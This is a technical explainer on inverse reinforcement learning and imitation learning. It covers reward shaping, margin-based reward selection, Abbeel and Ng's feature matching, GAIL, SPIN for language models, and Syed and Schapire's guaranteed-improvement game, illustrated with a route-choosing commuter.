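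A stricter allowance removes some of these rewards, but Kim and colleagues warn that making it too strict can lead to trivial ones. They tested two allowances in small random environments where the true reward was itself nearly constant, at 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. With their discount factor of 0.95, always taking the better action returns 20 and always taking the worse one returns 18, and this difference of 2 is the largest the bound permits. The stricter allowance, a tenth of the looser one, led to behaviour closer to the true optimum.

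### Shaping

A narrow range of rewards guarantees that policies differ little, but a wide range doesn't guarantee that they differ at all. The reason is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The value terms in the recipe for feasible rewards are a case of shaping, and the added terms cancel along a trajectory in the same way. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) credits this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and others, and extends it to describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

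Apply shaping to the zero reward in the town-and-coast example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of −10 for town and 0 for the coast:

| Today | Tomorrow | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Town | Town | 1 |
| Town | Coast | 10 |
| Coast | Coast | 0 |
| Coast | Town | −9 |

Every policy that starts in town has a return of exactly 10, even though anyone reading this table would think it describes somebody who longs to get to the coast and hates to leave. Staying in town earns 1 a day forever, for a discounted total of 10. Moving to the coast for good earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Going back and forth earns 10, then loses 9, and so on, which also comes to 10 after discounting.

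This reward is just as degenerate as zero, although its entries range from −9 to 10, so varied entries do not reliably show that a reward is non-degenerate. A better check is to compute the highest and lowest returns that any policy can achieve. If they are equal, the reward does not rank any policy above another.

Shaping adds to the learner's uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants, but it creates no room for improvement. It shifts the demonstrator's return and the maximum by the same amount, so a suboptimality gap of zero stays zero. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the importance of recovering the true preferences depends on the purpose. The wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it leads to the right behaviour, but not for a researcher trying to learn somebody's motives.

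### Picking the reward that favours the demonstrator most

Ng and Russell's remedy for arbitrary answers was to choose, from all the feasible rewards, the one that most clearly distinguishes the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. In the notation of their condition, where the demonstrator's action is $a_1$ in every state, the learner solves

$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

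subject to the feasibility condition and $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ for every state.

The expression in square brackets is the advantage of the demonstrator's action over action $a$ in state $s$. The minimum over $a$ is the *margin*, the lead of the demonstrator's action over the next-best action, and the learner adds up the margins over all states. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the bound $R_{\max}$ stops the margins from growing without limit, since doubling all the rewards doubles every margin. The last term is an *L1 penalty*, which penalizes the total size of the rewards and so encourages the learner to leave most states at zero. The whole problem is a linear program.

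For the retired driver who always picks town, the margin in both states is $R(\text{town}) - R(\text{coast})$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the learner maximizes

$$2\big[R(\text{town}) - R(\text{coast})\big] - \lambda\big[\,|R(\text{town})| + |R(\text{coast})|\,\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is below 2, the recovered reward is 1 for town and −1 for the coast. Her behaviour showed only that she likes town at least as much as the coast, but the remedy turns this into the strongest preference the bound allows.

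If $\lambda$ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the answer is zero for both. Zhu and colleagues derive the general threshold at which this happens, and suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward. For the guard who always switches, no value of $\lambda$ gives a nontrivial reward, because the only feasible rewards are constants. Their margins are all zero, so any penalty makes zero the best choice.

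The same method works for the commuter, with each weight kept between −1 and 1. The first two rows of this table are rewards from the earlier discussion, rescaled to fit the bound. The third row has the largest margin.

| Weights (speed, safety) | Route A | Route B | Route C | Margin of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.33) | −0.83 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
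| (−1, −0.6) | −1.02 | −1.02 | −0.80 | 0.22 |

The driver now appears to dislike both speed and safety, so both weights have the wrong sign, and C is the best route because it offers little of either. Switching to B loses 0.22 a day under this reward but gains 0.15 under the true one. Nothing in the recordings favours these weights over those in the other two rows, and Ng and Russell describe their selection rules as heuristics.

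The remedy removes the arbitrariness. A daily margin of 0.22 adds up to 2.2 in discounted return, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.01 has to choose C on all but about half a per cent of days, with later days weighted less. But the remedy also makes the original limit stricter. A positive margin in every state rules out the ties that might have led a planner to B by luck, so a learner that optimizes the inferred reward can only copy the demonstrator.

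When the demonstrator is optimal, the margin can be a sensible guide to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues gave the program the optimal policy for a known reward on a 16 × 16 grid. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, on a scale where proportional rewards score 1 and a random reward scores around 0. The best action was the same under both rewards in 94 per cent of states. The program requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal under the inferred reward, so in the other 6 per cent another action must tie with the demonstrator's, exactly or to within numerical error. Such ties can remain even when the total margin is as large as possible.

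*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more recent version of this idea, in which the demonstrator's action must beat each alternative by at least 1, with some allowance for falling short. A constant reward makes every margin zero, so it can meet this requirement only by using the allowance in every case.

Kim and colleagues (2024) propose a less demanding rule, which maximizes the demonstrator's lead over a single policy that the researchers assume is worse, such as choosing actions at random. Any reward that gives the demonstrator a positive lead over that policy isn't degenerate. For the commuter, with exact feasibility and the same bounds on the weights, this rule selects (−1, 0.5), under which B and C tie, so it removes the degenerate reward but not every tie. The rule also depends on the random policy being poor. Kim and colleagues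 argue that a random policy is unlikely to be optimal, which is reasonable, but it can still be better than the demonstrator. Choosing among the three routes at random has an average true value of about 0.57 a day, compared with 0.50 for the driver's habit.

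## Feature matching and equal performance

A learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without finding out what the demonstrator wants. If the reward is linear in the features, a policy's return depends only on its feature expectations, so a learner with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator will earn the same return under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm uses this fact.

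### The algorithm

The learner knows the environment and the list of features, and it has estimated the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu(\pi_E)$ from recordings. It looks for a policy $\tilde\pi$ with

$$\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The search goes as follows:

1. Pick any policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
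2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1.
3. If that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

In symbols, the margin in round $i$ is

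$$t^{(i)} = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_{j < i}\; w \cdot \left(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi^{(j)})\right).$$

The search produces a list of policies, which the learner then mixes. It computes the weighted average of their feature expectations that comes closest to the demonstrator's. At the start of each run, it draws one policy from the list, using the weights as probabilities, and follows that policy throughout. The margin in step 2 equals the distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations to the nearest such average, so when the search stops, the best mix is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations.

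Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrator. But the reward in step 2 is only a guess used to find the next policy, and the learner can discard it afterwards.

Take the commuter who always drives route C, and suppose that the random first pick is route A. In daily scores, the search runs like this:

| Round | Guessed weights (speed, safety) | Margin of C | Best route under the guess |
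|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.80, 0.60) | 0.50 | B |
| 2 | (−0.86, −0.51) | 0.19 | C |
| 3 | any | 0 | search stops |

C is slower and safer than A, so the learner first guesses that the driver dislikes speed and likes safety. Route B scores −0.06 under that guess and C scores −0.10, so B joins the list. The learner then guesses that the driver dislikes both speed and safety, which is the same mistaken reward, up to scale, that Ng and Russell's rule gave. C is the best route under this second guess, so the list becomes A, B and C. The mix closest to the driver's habit is to take C every day. Both guesses were wrong, but the learner performs exactly as well as the driver.

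### A bound on both sides

Let $w^*$ be the true weights, whose sizes add up to at most 1. Then

$$\left|J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_E)\right| = \left|w^* \cdot \left(\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\right)\right| \le \|w^*\|_2 \,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because return is linear in the feature expectations. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. The third holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the learner matches the commuter's daily scores to within 0.01, its true daily value lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

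The matching bound holds under the true reward, but only for policies that match the demonstrator. Better policies may exist, and a learner that stopped matching might find one. The limit on feasible rewards covers every policy, but only under rewards the learner has inferred, so it leaves open how well any policy does under the true reward.

The derivation also makes no use of an optimum. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize a reward "without necessarily succeeding", and the bound doesn't need even the trying. A learner could match somebody who chose a route each morning by tossing a coin. If the demonstrator falls short, the learner falls short with them:

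$$\text{gap}(\tilde\pi) \ge \text{gap}(\pi_E) - \varepsilon.$$

The commuter loses 0.15 a day by ignoring route B, and so does the learner. In a blog post preserved on Arbital as *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano concluded that the method can never outperform the demonstrator and will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. This is true of the mixed policy, to within the tolerance, if the true reward depends only on the listed features.

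Feature matching cannot improve on the demonstrator because a learner that allows some weights $w$ also allows $-w$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates the aim as finding the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights. Route B gains 0.15 a day under (0.5, 0.5) but loses 0.15 under (−0.5, −0.5). Any policy that departs from the demonstrator's feature expectations likewise loses under some allowed weights, so the learner can rule out a loss only by matching them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption about reversed rewards when it sets the goal of performing as well as the demonstrator "no matter the true reward function". Syed and Schapire, who wanted a method that could do better, restricted the signs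 of the weights.

### Rounds, recordings and missing features

Abbeel and Ng prove that with $k$ features the search stops after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

Each feature expectation lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no two policies are further apart than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$. As long as the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$, which is slightly below 1. The bound is the number of such rounds needed to reduce the largest possible distance to $\varepsilon$. It is very loose for the commuter, where $\gamma = 0.9$ and the tolerance is 0.1 in return, because it allows about 200,000 rounds and the search above took three.

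A simpler version of step 2, called the projection method, keeps one running mix and points the weights from that mix towards the demonstrator. Zahavy and colleagues showed that this is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimizing convex functions, which removes the logarithm from the bound. They also added steps that take weight away from unhelpful policies, so that the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states that the original widest-margin version has a better theoretical rate than the projection method, and that the 2004 experiments had suggested this. However, Abbeel and Ng reported similar speeds in those experiments, with the projection method slightly ahead. Faster methods bring the learner to the demonstrator's level sooner but do not raise that level.

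Recordings are the other cost. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's return with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

recorded trajectories. The proof bounds the chance that the average of each feature is far off, then adds up those chances over all $k$ features. The size of the environment doesn't appear in the formula, so a learner can match a demonstrator in a huge environment from a moderate number of recordings if the list of features is short.

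A short list has its own risk, because the true reward may depend on something that isn't on it. Suppose that the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s) + u(s)$, where the leftover $u(s)$ is never larger than $u_{\max}$ in size. The leftover can raise or lower any policy's return by at most $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\left|J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_E)\right| \le \varepsilon + \frac{2u_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

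Abbeel and Ng describe this as a graceful loss of performance. A fourth route could have the same speed and safety as C, but also a river view the driver would enjoy. The learner can't distinguish the two routes. It might choose the river route and make the driver happier by luck, or it might choose C and lose the view if the driver was already taking the river route.

Matching also requires the learner to be able to do what the demonstrator does. In Arbital's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. Collecting stars then becomes the best way to tell the human from the learner, so the guessed reward is higher for collecting them. A learner trained on that reward may chase stars it can't catch and score very few points, even if it could have equalled the human's score by other means.

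### "Comparable to or better than"

The algorithm offers two kinds of output, the mix and the list, and the upper limit on performance applies only to the mix. The limit is therefore consistent with Abbeel and Ng's concluding statement that the policy found will have performance "comparable to or better than that of the expert".

When the search stops, the list has this property:

$$\text{for every } w \text{ with } \|w\|_2 \le 1 \text{ there is an } i \text{ such that } w\cdot\mu(\pi^{(i)}) \ge w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) - \varepsilon.$$

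The algorithm stops when there are no weights under which the demonstrator beats every listed policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the true weights, at least one listed policy is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the demonstrator's. The learner doesn't know which one, because it doesn't know the true weights and different weights may call for different policies.

Some of the listed policies may be much better than the demonstrator's. A and B, both on the commuter's list, beat C under the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer test the policies and choose an acceptable one. A designer would presumably choose B, but the gain would come from already knowing that speed and safety are good. B is on the list only because it scored well under a wrong guess of the weights. If the random first pick had been C, the search would have stopped at once and left the designer no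 other policy to test.

Abbeel and Ng point out that the designer can save work because at most $k+1$ of the policies are needed to reproduce the closest mix. For the commuter, C alone reproduces it, so a shortlist made this way could leave out B. The proof of their theorem about recordings bounds the difference between the learner's return and the demonstrator's in both directions. The theorem itself states only that the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's minus $\varepsilon$, which can mislead readers into thinking the return could be far higher.

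### The gridworld and the five drivers

The first experiments took place on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature, and about one in ten carried a positive reward. The learner could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of attempts produced a random move instead. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying actions directly. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen the demonstrator act, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the demonstrator took each action there. Feature matching came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few recordings. The first copying method needed far more, and the other two never caught up because their rules were too crude to express the demonstrator's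 policy. The bound requires many more recordings than feature matching needed in this experiment. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 100,000 recordings to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a return within 10 of the demonstrator's, where the maximum possible return is 100.

These tests could show how quickly the learner reaches the demonstrator's level, but not whether it could exceed that level, because the demonstrator was already optimal. The experimenters also scored the learner by the best policy on its list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

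In the driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles of driving. The car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other cars, so avoiding a crash sometimes meant leaving the road. Of the 15 features, five described the car's position across the road and ten described its distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the policies it had produced for each style and chose one.

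| Style | Collisions, demonstrated | Collisions, learned | Guessed weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 |

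The learner reproduced dangerous driving as readily as careful driving. The weights it inferred also make sense, although the method doesn't guarantee meaningful weights. For example, the middle-lane driver hit cars out of indifference, and the weight on collisions is close to zero.

The nasty learner hit cars about 14 per cent more often than the demonstrator, so it outperformed the demonstrator if hitting cars is the true reward. This doesn't violate the bound, because the bound applies to the closest mix of policies and the researchers picked a single policy by eye. That policy also differed from the demonstrator in lane use, spending 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane compared with the demonstrator's 47 per cent. In the two other styles with collisions, the learner hit slightly fewer cars than the demonstrator, so the table doesn't show a general tendency to improve.

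### Matching every state and action

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature list is complete, and matching feature expectations means matching the occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that if the learner considers every possible reward and has no prior preference among them, inferring a reward and then optimizing it gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Their proof uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which favours policies that are as random as the data allow.

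Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward. If the match is only approximate, and no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\left|J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E)\right| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left|d^{\pi}(s,a) - d_E(s,a)\right|.$$

This removes the error from missing features, and with it any chance of beating the demonstrator by more than the error in the match.

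An exact match is impractical in a large environment, because a few recordings leave most of the table empty, and the learner would have to avoid every combination it hadn't seen. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, therefore trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The other, the learner's policy, is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two. With ideal training, the learner minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical.

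Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, including making a simulated humanoid run. They scaled the scores so that the demonstrator got 1 and random behaviour got 0. GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the physics-simulator tasks. On the humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while direct copying of actions never passed 0.6. Matching a short list of features did worse than random behaviour on the four-legged Ant robot. The demonstrators were themselves programs trained on the true reward, so there may have been little room to score above 1.

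### Language models

Researchers have also applied this idea to training language models, where the state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the demonstrations are example responses. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SPIN. It starts with a model already trained on the examples, which writes its own responses to the same prompts. The researchers then train the model to raise the probability of the example responses relative to its own, and repeat the process with the new model.

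They prove that training settles only when the model's distribution of responses is the same as that of the examples. With ideal training, one round changes the model from $p_t$ to

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of the examples, and $\lambda$ a setting that makes the steps smaller as it grows. Suppose that the examples answer a certain question wrongly 20 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong 40 per cent of the time will improve. But a model that is wrong only 10 per cent of the time will get worse, and with $\lambda = 2$ its error rate rises to about 14 per cent after one round and then approaches 20.

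The "weak to strong" in the title is relative to the model's own starting point. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. It gained 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed set of human data "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model. In their experiments, though, the example dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the demonstrator wasn't human.

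Later work has made the matching more reliable without changing its target. *SPACE* (2025) guarantees that the model reaches the distribution of the examples and stays there. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that SPIN belongs to the same family as GAIL, assuming that the model can represent the demonstrator's distribution. It also notes that an example response is sometimes worse than the model's own, which makes the training signal misleading. The paper's more stable variant raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 51.6 to 57.1 on a test of science questions, compared with 54.5 for ordinary training on the examples. A survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), describes the outcome of SPIN as "a demonstration-level policy".

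In one recent result, the student appears to do slightly better than its demonstrator. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models to write responses that a discriminator could not tell from those of GPT-5-Chat. The best of them scored 52.1 on the main test, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat, and led by 0.6 to 1.7 points on three other tests. The researchers call the two comparable, which seems right. GPT-4o, another model, gave the scores, and it had given the student 50.0 before this training. The researchers also kept whichever version of the student GPT-4o scored highest. Like the designer who picks a policy from Abbeel and Ng's list, they used a judgement of quality that the demonstrations didn't contain.

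Chi and colleagues also froze the discriminator, so that the student maximized a fixed reward. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), quite unlike its teacher's. This didn't happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

When the demonstrator is much stronger than the learner, the learner may fall well short of matching it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained a model on human poems by having it compete with a critic that tried to pick out the human's work. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the human's 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for ordinary training on the same poems. A model as good as the human poets would be preferred about half the time, ties aside.

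## When improvement over the demonstrator can be guaranteed

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire objected that Abbeel and Ng's bound for feature matching guarantees a learner that does almost as well as the demonstrator, but also "almost as badly". They wanted to keep the lower bound on the learner's performance and drop the upper bound. To do so, they used knowledge of whether more of a feature is good or bad, which designers often have but feature matching ignores.

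### A game against the least favourable reward

Syed and Schapire ask the designer to define every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. In a driving simulator, for example, one feature would be the absence of collisions. The true weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner knows nothing else about them.

The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a policy, and the opponent picks weights from the reward class $W$. The learner's score is its own return minus the demonstrator's under those weights, and the opponent tries to make this score as low as possible. With its best policy, the learner can be sure of scoring at least

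$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w \in W}\,\left[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\right].$$

This number is the *guaranteed improvement*. If the true weights are in $W$, the learner's best policy beats the demonstrator by at least $v^*$. It can't be negative, because the learner can score zero by copying the demonstrator. The policy may be a mix of several policies, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, simplify the formula. The score is a weighted average of the learner's gains on the separate features, and it is lowest when all the weight falls on the smallest gain. Therefore

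$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\,\left[\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_i(\pi_E)\right].$$

To guarantee a gain, the learner has to do better than the demonstrator on every feature at once.

If the commuter always takes route C, a learner that takes B instead gains 0.1 a day in speed and 0.2 in safety, so it is guaranteed a gain of at least 0.1 a day under every weighting. The learner can guarantee more by trading some of the extra safety for speed. If it takes A one day in eight and B on the other days, it gains an average of 0.1375 a day on both features, and therefore under every weighting. The table shows the daily gain over C.

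| Weights (speed, safety) | Route A | Route B | A one day in eight, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.1375 |
| (0.625, 0.375) | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the true weights | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1375 |
| (0, 1) | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1375 |

No policy guarantees a gain of more than 0.1375, because neither route gains more than that under the weights in the second row. Under the true weights, taking B every day would gain slightly more than the mix, but the learner doesn't know those weights.

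### The test for a guarantee

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first. Syed and Schapire use it to swap the two operations:

$$v^* = \min_{w \in W}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\right] = \min_{w \in W}\,\text{gap}_w(\pi_E).$$

They need the swap to show that $v^*$ isn't negative, because their learner mixes only deterministic policies and the demonstrator may act at random. The equation also means that the guaranteed improvement equals the demonstrator's smallest suboptimality gap under any reward in the class. Syed and Schapire don't state the following test, but it follows directly from their equation:

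*For a compact convex reward class, the guaranteed improvement is positive exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under no reward in the class.*

A class is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it includes every weighted average of its members. The rewards needn't be linear in a short list of features for the minimax theorem to apply, because a policy's return is always linear in the reward and in the policy's occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope.

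If the demonstrator is optimal under some reward $r_0$ in the class, no policy can outperform it under $r_0$. The opponent can therefore choose $r_0$ against any policy, which keeps the learner's gain at or below zero. Copying the demonstrator gives a gain of zero, so $v^* = 0$.

Now suppose that the demonstrator is not optimal under any reward in the class. Then the gap is positive under every reward in the class. Since the gap is continuous in the reward and the class is compact, the gap attains a minimum over the class. This minimum is positive and, by the minimax theorem, equals $v^*$.

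The second half is the surprising one. When each reward has some policy that beats the demonstrator, perhaps a different one for each reward, a single policy beats the demonstrator under all of them.

Game theorists know this result in another form, as the theorem that a strategy is strictly dominated by some mixed strategy exactly when it is never a best response. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) attributes the theorem to Pearce (1984) and proves it with a separating hyperplane. In the learner's game, the features are the opponent's possible moves and the weights are the probabilities of those moves.

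Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, gives a small game that shows why mixing policies can be necessary to beat the demonstrator. Suppose the game's options are three routes. The first scores 6 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 2 and 5, and the third scores 3 and 3. Neither of the first two routes beats the third on both features, but a driver who takes the first route one day in three and the second on the other days averages 3⅓ on both, which is better than always taking the third. Long also proves that with $k$ features, whenever some mix beats the demonstrator on all of them, a mix of at most $k$ deterministic policies does too.

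Under the test, inverse reinforcement learning from an optimal demonstrator needs a reward that is in both the reward class and the feasible reward set, whereas guaranteed improvement is possible only if no such reward exists. If the class is compact and convex, exactly one of the two is possible for any given demonstrator. When the commuter's weights had to be non-negative and add up to 1, the solver found that no weights made route C optimal. This proved that a learner could be guaranteed to do better than the driver, provided that the true weights were in the class.

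However, improvement can't always be guaranteed, even when the demonstrator is suboptimal. A second driver always takes route A, which is worth 0.55 a day under the true weights, against 0.65 for B. But A is the fastest route, and the reward class includes a reward that counts only speed. The driver is optimal under that reward, so the guaranteed improvement is zero. Any other policy would be slower, so the learner has to copy the driver to be sure of doing no worse.

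The test also requires the class of possible rewards to be convex. Suppose the learner knows that a third driver either loves speed or hates it, and this driver always takes B, the second-fastest route. B is optimal in neither case. Yet a faster policy is worse if the driver hates speed, and a slower one is worse if the driver loves it, so no improvement is guaranteed. The average of the two rewards is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including B. One has to add such averages to the class before applying the test.

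### How much the learner has to know

Abbeel and Ng allowed weights of either sign. Syed and Schapire show that their own method can handle the same rewards if the designer lists each feature along with its negation and adds a feature that is always zero. They remark that this forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner mimics the demonstrator. This follows from the test, because equal weights on speed and negated speed give a reward of zero everywhere, and every demonstrator is optimal under that reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) obtains the same value of zero for a wider family of imitation methods, in which the negative of every allowed reward is also allowed.

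Syed and Schapire advise designers to include both a feature and its negation if they are unsure how the feature relates to the reward. That advice is safe, but a single doubtful feature is enough to remove the guarantee of improvement. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter likes speed but not whether the commuter likes or dislikes safety. Equal weights on safety and negated safety again give a reward of zero, so $v^* = 0$.

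Even so, the learner has a safe alternative to copying. Taking A two days in five and B on the other three gives an average safety score of 0.5, the same as C, and a speed score of 0.72 instead of 0.5. This policy can't make the commuter worse off, and it helps if speed matters at all. If the learner also knows that speed carries at least a tenth of the total weight, it can guarantee a gain of 0.022 a day without knowing anything about safety. This works because every nonzero weighting that makes C optimal gives speed a negative weight. What the learner needs to know therefore depends on which mistake the demonstrator makes.

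Knowing the signs of the weights isn't always enough to guarantee improvement. Syed and colleagues describe a scale of ignorance from a single feature to one for every state-action pair. With a single feature, the learner knows the reward, and the guaranteed improvement is the demonstrator's whole suboptimality gap. With a feature for every pair, the weights could all be equal, which would make the reward constant, so no improvement is guaranteed even though no weight is negative. No policy could spend more time than the demonstrator on every pair, since the shares of time add up to 1.

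A designer can also exclude unwanted rewards with other kinds of information, such as the declared levels of suboptimality that Kim and colleagues use.

### Finding the policy

Written out in full, the game has a column for every deterministic policy. A 128 by 128 grid with four actions has $4^{16384}$ of them, far too many to list. Syed and Schapire avoid this with a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games, in which the learner adjusts the weights little by little:

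1. Start with equal weights on all $k$ features.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compute how much this policy gains or loses on each feature compared with the demonstrator.
4. Lower the weights of features on which it did well relative to those on which it did badly.
5. Repeat for $T$ rounds, then mix the $T$ policies in equal shares.

Step 4 multiplies each weight by a power of a number slightly below 1, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

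$$w_i \;\propto\; w_i\,\beta^{\,(1-\gamma)\left(\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(\pi_E)\right)/4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

For the commuter, the algorithm picks route B in the first round. B gains more in safety than in speed, so the algorithm shifts weight towards speed. Once speed has more than five eighths of the weight, A becomes the best route. A gains 0.4 in speed but loses 0.3 in safety, so one round of A shifts the weights towards safety seven times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as one round of B shifts them towards speed. Over many rounds, the algorithm therefore picks B seven times for every time it picks A, which gives the mix that takes A one day in eight.

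Syed and Schapire prove that the final mix $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, given enough rounds and recordings. The bound has no upper half. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$. Going from 64 features to 128 raises the number of rounds by a sixth and would more than double theirs. The formula for recordings also lacks their factor of $k$, but Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis would work for the older algorithm.

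The inequality covers the average over all the policies in the mix, not each run. On the day in eight when the commuter takes A, the safety score is 0.2 instead of 0.5, which is a bad day for somebody who cares only about safety. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, make a related objection: outperforming demonstrations on average doesn't ensure that the result is acceptable to the person who gave each one. Their learner tries to beat individual recordings on every cost feature, such as a lunar lander's distance from the pad and its rate of spin. For feature $k$, the penalty is

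$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha_k\left[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\right] + 1\right),$$

where $f_k(\xi)$ is the cost of the learner's trajectory, $f_k(\tilde\xi)$ is the cost of the recorded one, and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin. The penalty is zero only if the learner's cost is lower by at least $1/\alpha_k$. If all the penalties are zero, the learner's trajectory costs less under any non-negative weights that aren't all zero. This is a stricter demand than a positive $v^*$, and it too depends on knowing which direction is better for each feature.

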